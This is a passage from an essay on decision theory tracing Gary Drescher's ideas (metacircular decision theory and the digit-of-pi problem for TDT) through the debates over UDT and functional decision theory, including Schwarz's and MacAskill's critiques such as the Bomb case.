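Drescher's own proposal was metacircular decision theory (MCDT), which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 20 August 2009. MCDT starts from a difficulty that any agent faces when reasoning about itself.

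Suppose an agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, and each action is worth its number. The agent evaluates A7 and gets 7. Then it considers A6. It knows that it always picks the most valuable action and that an action worth 7 is available, so it infers that if it chose A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7. This follows from what the agent knows about itself, but A6 is worth only 6, so the agent can't use the result to compare the two actions. To evaluate A6 properly, the agent has to leave out some of what it knows, in this case that it picks the best action.

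Decision theories can be seen as different rules about what to leave out. CDT keeps the contents of Newcomb's box fixed and ignores the link between act and prediction, while Drescher's one-boxer does the reverse. In MCDT, the agent makes this choice too. It considers different sets of facts to omit, asks which set would lead to the best outcome if it then chose its action on that basis, and adopts that set. It then repeats the evaluation from its new standpoint until the result stops changing. Most people would like a decision theory to approve of itself when an agent uses it to choose among decision theories. Drescher wanted to make this self-approval the theory itself. (In this exchange he also used "FDT" to mean "Fatalist Decision Theory", which has no connection with functional decision theory.)

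Yudkowsky objected that the agent must already have some way of judging which set of facts "would lead to" the best outcome. Suppose it starts with CDT at 7 a.m. It will see an advantage in being a one-boxer if a predictor examines it later, because changing its code now will affect what that predictor finds. It will see no advantage if the predictor examined it at 6 a.m. It therefore settles on using TDT when its code has its effects after 7 a.m. and CDT when the effects came earlier, and it will keep approving of this hybrid however often it reconsiders. An agent that started with a different theory could settle on a different policy. So MCDT looks more like a test for decision theories than a complete theory.

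Drescher conceded that he had specified MCDT hastily and that it was "too simpleminded to be correct". He called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own, but he still wanted a common standard for comparing theories. He argued that people don't have TDT built in, so they need a reason to adopt it, and that the reason has to work even for someone who becomes convinced only after the predictor has taken its snapshot. He suggested describing TDT as a view about what would be true "if-timelessly" you acted in some way, and CDT as a view about what would be true "if-causally" you did. This puts TDT in the form of the subjunctive relation in *Good and Real*.

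### Could an agent choose a digit of pi?

TDT changes everything that depends on the agent's decision, so the definition of "depends" matters a great deal. When Drescher asked Yudkowsky for one, Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on your decision if, given what you already know, supposing a particular decision lets you infer something new about the computation's result. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (February 2010) described a game in which this definition leads to the wrong advice.

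It is a version of the transparent-boxes problem. The predictor infallibly works out whether D is true, where D is the claim that you would take the large box alone on seeing $1 million in it. It also picks an enormous number *i* at random and works out whether E is true, where E is the claim that the *i*th digit of pi is zero. It puts the million in the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true. You know *i*, but you can't calculate a digit so far out, so you give E a probability of 0.1. If everyone who finds the large box empty takes both boxes, the results are as follows.

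| On seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box alone | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Takes both | Full, $1,001,000 | Empty, $1,000 | $101,000 |

Suppose you walk in and see the million. You now know that exactly one of D and E is true. If your decision computation yields "one box", D is true and the digit isn't zero, and if it yields "both", D is false and the digit is zero. You learn something new about the digit from each supposition, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on your decision, and TDT changes the digit whenever it changes the decision. An agent with a strong enough wish for the digit to be zero would take both boxes to make it zero, even though nobody has any choice about the digits of pi.

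The agent may not even need the peculiar wish. If the digit always adjusts so that exactly one of D and E is true, the box stays full whichever choice the agent considers, and taking both boxes seems to be worth the usual extra $1,000.

Drescher defended one-boxing by imagining a large number of trials, each with its own player and its own digit. About 10% of one-boxers get a zero, and so do about 10% of two-boxers, so taking both boxes doesn't change the chance of a zero. But 90% of the one-boxers get the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers. A commenter pointed out that some two-boxers get the million here, whereas none do in the original problem. These players all have a zero, and they do best of all. Why shouldn't someone who already sees the million choose to join them? Drescher replied that you can't choose to join them if the box would probably have been empty had you taken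 both. He needed the same claim in the original transparent-boxes problem, so the trials won't persuade anyone who rejected it there.

### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky accepted that the example had exposed an unfinished part of TDT and suggested two ways to finish it. One was to graph which mathematical facts make which others true. The other, which he preferred, was to separate what you learn by mathematical reasoning from what you learn by looking at the world. You know that exactly one of D and E is true only because you looked in a box, so the graph should treat the contents of the box as a physical effect of D and E. Changing your decision then changes D and the contents of the box, but not the digit.

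The principle behind this repair is that you control something only if your uncertainty about it is correlated with your uncertainty about your decision in a way that doesn't rely on anyone having already computed the decision. Otherwise, a statement that exactly one of two things is true could link your decision to an unrelated fact, such as the price of fish. Yudkowsky thought the rule looked a bit ad hoc, but he found that it also handled another case. Suppose Omega, the reliable predictor from counterfactual mugging, tells you that you and agent X will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega might have found the match by simulating you and comparing the answers. You have no control over the paper, so you should defect. One commenter disagreed, since a guaranteed match leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection,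 and mutual cooperation is better. However, if a guaranteed match were enough to give you control, it would be hard to explain why you don't control the digit of pi.

Drescher doubted both repairs. He asked what the arrows in a graph of mathematics would stand for, if not logical inference, and what would keep them from forming cycles. He also argued that if we had a procedure for working out what would follow from a different mathematical fact, we could use it directly to determine whether one-boxing leads to the million, and the rest of TDT would be unnecessary. Dai had the same doubt and said Yudkowsky's explanation hadn't resolved it.

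Drescher objected to the second repair by describing an automatic theorem prover that displays the result of a proof. Someone who reads the screen learns a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object. If TDT bars the agent from using such facts, the agent can no longer rely on a computer's proofs and will make even worse mistakes. If TDT allows them, the predictor can prove from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box will contain $1 million, and tell the agent so while its eyes are shut. The agent would then have the troublesome fact without having seen the money.

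Yudkowsky refined the proposal during the discussion, putting mathematical uncertainty in one graph and building physical uncertainty on top of it. Drescher kept asking what "depends" meant in each new version. The graph's arrows were supposed to show what depends on the decision, but drawing them seemed to require already knowing this. Yudkowsky was thinking aloud, and the discussion ended without a finished theory. In their 2017 paper on FDT, he and Soares acknowledged that they still lacked a general account of this logical structure.

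### Does UDT assume its answer too?

Dai showed that UDT handles the digit-of-pi problem without modification. He wrote a short world-program that computes E, predicts what the agent's algorithm S would do on seeing the million, fills the box if exactly one of the two is true, and then runs S. He represented the agent's wish for a zero by adding a billion-dollar bonus if E is true.

If S takes both boxes on seeing the million, it has a 10% chance of getting $1,001,000 plus the bonus and a 90% chance of getting $1,000. If S takes one box, it has a 10% chance of getting $1,000 plus the bonus and a 90% chance of getting $1,000,000. The chance of the bonus is 10% either way, so one-boxing yields $799,100 more on average. Since the agent doesn't update on seeing the million, it never treats "exactly one of D and E is true" as a fixed fact it can use to infer the digit.

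Drescher called this very elegant, but thought the important step was writing the program, which comes before the calculation. Dai used S both for the agent and for whatever the predictor examines, so a different output from S changes the prediction. For the ordinary transparent-boxes problem, Drescher offered a program in which the predictor examines S1, a fixed algorithm that in fact gives the same answers as S. If S had returned something else, S1 would be unaffected, the prediction would stand, and the agent would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. In a second program, the predictor's fixed algorithm gives the opposite answer to S, and the contents of the box again don't vary with S.

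A defender of CDT believes that, in the real world, your decision and the prediction match but would have differed if you had decided otherwise. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one and his own was wrong, but he thought someone still had to explain why. Without that explanation, UDT might tacitly assume what it was meant to work out.

Dai answered that S is the agent's actual code, not a variable that the programmer can put wherever he chooses. A real AI would consider all possible world-programs and look for those that run its code on the inputs it has received. In a puzzle like this one, we can assume that Omega has given it good evidence about which program it is in. This works well for a predictor that runs the agent's own code. If the predictor uses different code that happens to give the same answers, the agent has to decide whether to count that code as another instance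 of itself, and Drescher's question arises again.

Another commenter argued that the world-program is part of the problem statement. If two programs give different payouts for some output of S, they describe different problems, and a puzzle that fits both is underspecified. Drescher replied that his program and Dai's describe the same physical events and pay the same amount for S's actual output. They differ only about what would have happened if S had returned something else, which he said a decision theory is supposed to determine. He therefore thought the solution was underspecified, rather than the problem. The commenter was unconvinced, and thought Drescher's version described a game in which Omega never really offers the player a choice.

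I think Drescher has the better of this exchange.

 The two programs run identically, so nothing in how they run could show a two-boxer that Dai's is the right one.

Drescher came to regard both MCDT and the book's approach as inadequate. The evidence is a comment by Dai on the LessWrong discussion *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, which reports what Drescher had told him. Dai must have written it after Drescher proposed MCDT in August 2009. Dai added that Drescher had recently been "rebooting" his thinking to look for the right approach afresh, and that he seemed to find UDT more promising but was not sure it was right.

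## What did functional decision theory take from Drescher?

Yudkowsky and Soares name Drescher twice in the text of *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). He is one of six writers whose ideas they call reminiscent of FDT, along with Dai, Yudkowsky himself and the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Later they credit him with the transparent-boxes problem, the only thing they explicitly take from him. They don't discuss his subjunctive relation, his dual-simulation problem or his account of choice in a deterministic world. They also don't say that his book influenced FDT, though they do credit the philosopher James Joyce with influencing it, and they borrow his theorem about expected utility.

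### What an FDT agent decides

An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. A CDT agent asks which physical act would lead to the best outcome. The answers can differ when something else in the world computes the same function.

The paper returns to Yudkowsky's example of two distant calculators, which now compute 6288 + 1048 and may differ in design. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function that the calculators compute. A fault in one calculator would weaken the link without removing it. The link doesn't require a shared history, since calculators built by humans and by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would still show the same answer.

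Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's answer, the scribe would have written something else had the answer been different. A coincidental match isn't subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A predictor who models an agent's reasoning is like the second calculator, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But like a TDT agent, it still smokes when smoking and cancer only share a cause, because that cause doesn't compute anything about its decision. Yudkowsky supports treating the two cases differently by arguing that a CDT agent would commit to taking one box before the prediction, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

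The formulas for the two theories are very similar:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. E(V | …) is the expected value under the stated conditions, and argmax_a picks the action *a* with the highest expected value. "Do" is the same graph surgery that TDT uses. A CDT agent performs it on ACT, its physical act, while an FDT agent performs it on the output of its decision function.

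The observation x also plays a different part. A CDT agent updates on it, which rules out every situation in which it would have seen something else. An FDT agent uses it only to select the node for surgery, namely the output of its function when it observes x. Both differences therefore come down to where the agent intervenes, although an FDT agent also needs a graph that includes mathematical links as well as causal ones. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, but use the simpler one in the paper.)

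### How close is this to Drescher's relation?

Drescher's subjunctive relation also connects a possible choice with what would be true if you made it, and it includes causation as one kind of link. On both accounts, you can act for the sake of something you don't cause, without sending a signal into the past, and it is a mistake to imagine a different choice while holding a reliable prediction of that choice fixed.

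Drescher's account and FDT differ in how they link an agent's choice to things it doesn't cause. In Drescher's hand-raising example, the laws of physics connect his act to an earlier state of the universe. In FDT, two systems are linked because they compute the same function. Drescher could only stipulate that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would find the correct answer, whereas FDT can use the function they share. When an FDT agent facing its psychological twin imagines defecting, it imagines their shared function returning "defect", so in that imagined case the twin defects too. FDT makes this rule explicit, though a defender of CDT can still reject it.

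Drescher asks us to imagine that the universe had been in a different state, which is false but possible. FDT agents, however, have to reason about mathematical impossibilities, because a function that returns "one box" on some input couldn't have returned anything else, just as 6288 + 1048 couldn't have been 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wonders why they didn't have the agent simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That supposition could be true, and it seems closer to Drescher's approach.

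Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the term "subjunctive dependence" to distinguish this relation from causal and statistical dependence, and they don't credit the term to anyone. Philosophers routinely use "subjunctive" for claims about what would be the case, so the similarity to Drescher's terminology doesn't show that they borrowed the idea from him.

### The full box and the ride out of the desert

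Drescher's predictor in the transparent-boxes problem relies on an exact simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Their FDT agent sees $1 million in the large box and compares the two outputs its function could give on seeing a full box. The table assumes that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty.

| Output on seeing the million | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected winnings |
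|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The agent takes the large box alone. With these prizes, it would do so even if the predictor were right only slightly more than half the time. CDT and EDT agents still take both.

With Drescher's perfect simulation, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees the million, so there is something incoherent about seeing it and then taking both. With a 99% accurate predictor, one in a hundred people who would take both boxes does see the million, and goes home with $1,001,000. Drescher's point about what physical law rules out doesn't apply to this person, so the case for leaving the thousand depends on how people with each policy do on average.

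Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem is equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker, the desert rescue story. In their version, the payment is $1,000, your life is worth $1 million to you, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In both problems, someone gives you $1 million in value if and only if they predict that you will then give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because one story draws attention to the money left behind and the other to dying of thirst. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

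I find this last difference more important than they do. If people pay because they feel they owe the driver something, their willingness to pay is weak evidence of what a purely self-interested agent should do. Someone who is sure about taking both boxes can also use the equivalence in the other direction and conclude that a selfish hitchhiker should keep the money.

They give three further arguments for taking one box:

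- **Precommitment.** CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they had enough warning. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had.
- **Information.** An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, since it would take one box if it couldn't see the contents. A rational agent shouldn't expect free information to make it worse off.
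- **Utility.** Followers of CDT and EDT almost always find the large box empty, while followers of FDT almost always find it full.

They say that the other two arguments are persuasive because of the argument from utility. They suggest that everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse.

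### Who really gets more?

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He recommended another round of major revisions, and he says his disagreement with FDT wasn't his reason for opposing publication. He replies that the result in the transparent-box problem depends on whom we compare. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent faces a full box.

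Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but he argues that the best design would depend on the environment and that there are other ways to get the benefits. For example, a CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit is also a poor target for blackmail. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise. He calls FDT's advice "insane", then concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

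That concession seems right to me, and it weakens the argument from utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. A two-boxer can object that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't affect.

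Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So an FDT agent has the child, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy. A commenter objected that if the choices had to match exactly, each father would need a father in the same position, and the chain could never begin. Schwarz replied that he hadn't assumed a perfect match.

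### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher version of the transparent boxes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. Nobody else is alive, and nobody will ever predict you again.

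FDT implies that you should take the left box and burn. An agent with this policy almost never faces a bomb and saves $100, so the policy is worthwhile unless you value avoiding that death at more than about $10^26. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest payoff whenever you are certain what each act will bring you.

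Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replied that the principle ignores how you came to be in this position. He argued that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone looks in the boxes. Regretting the left box would be like regretting an excellent bet because you happened to lose. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the person facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. MacAskill can agree with Demski about why you would want the policy beforehand. He proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right kind of person to be.

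Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated you sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes the left box, so a real bomb means the predictor has made an error. UDT then allows you to take the right box, and the objection no longer applies. If the simulation sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. An agent that cared only about itself would still take the right box, but UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness. MacAskill's objection therefore still applies for people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way.

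The dispute reached an academic journal in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presented FDT and subjunctive dependence. It remains unsettled. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reports knowing of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, and says that Levinstein doesn't either. A reply on LessWrong repeated that FDT wins on fair problems, citing the equivalence between Parfit's Hitchhiker and the transparent boxes.

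A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, looks for a compromise. Its author suggests that FDT's supporters have really been studying which commitments to make. You commit now to doing whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, and later you keep your word, even in front of the bomb. You can then follow FDT's advice without calling the act itself rational. (The author doesn't regard this as the best way to understand FDT.)

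This is a sensible way to make the dispute less heated, but it gives up Drescher's goal of finding a reason that would persuade someone who first thinks about the problem after the predictor has taken the snapshot. A commitment made then comes too late to cause any benefit, so a person who needs a causal reason to commit has none.

### The missing account of dependence

An FDT agent needs a graph showing what would change if its function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to construct one. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure a solution would fit within Pearl's framework. In their paper, they assume the agent already has the right graph.

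Drescher had pressed Yudkowsky on this point in 2010. One of the paper's examples has much the same structure as his digit-of-pi problem. An honest predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: your house is free of termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Termites would cost you $1 million. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be good news about the house. An FDT agent refuses, because its graph has no arrow from its decision to the termites. Refusing is surely right, but the agent refuses because the person who drew the graph left that arrow out.

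Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that the conjecture could not have been false. Schwarz answers that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever they can derive from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing a different output would imply that the box is both empty and full. An FDT agent needs some way to suppose that one mathematical fact is different while keeping most of the others.

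MacAskill thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is computing your function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different functions if it means the same. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post replied that the calculators run one algorithm with different labels, and pointed to the philosopher David Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation.

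Many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent would apparently treat this as only a correlation and take both boxes. Demski was willing to accept that answer for very weak predictors. He also called the problem of defining these suppositions "grave", but argued that CDT and EDT would eventually face it too.

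The obvious remedy is to ask statistically what you would expect to happen if you learned that your function had a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into a form of EDT that doesn't update on its observations. If a gene made people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looked only at the gene, such an agent would take one box even though its decision doesn't affect its genes. FDT was supposed to avoid this. I think this is the most serious objection, because it applies even to someone who is happy to leave the visible thousand behind.

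### Who cites Drescher?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drescher's book for a problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, cites it for a way to present the case for two-boxing. If a friend could see inside the opaque box and you asked which choice would leave you richer, you already know the friend would say "both boxes", whatever is inside.

In the 2009 thread *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, a commenter recommended Drescher's book as "practically Less Wrong in book form" and joked about whether Drescher should sue the community for plagiarism or the community should sue him. Yudkowsky, despite his doubts about the book's ethics, called it "the reductionist book for now".

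In the same thread, Dai noted that the book had few reviews and almost no citations in Google Scholar. The FDT paper has since cited it, but the paper's authors came from the community that already admired the book. MacAskill's critique of FDT doesn't mention Drescher, and two other critics, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog, discuss the transparent boxes without saying where the problem came from.
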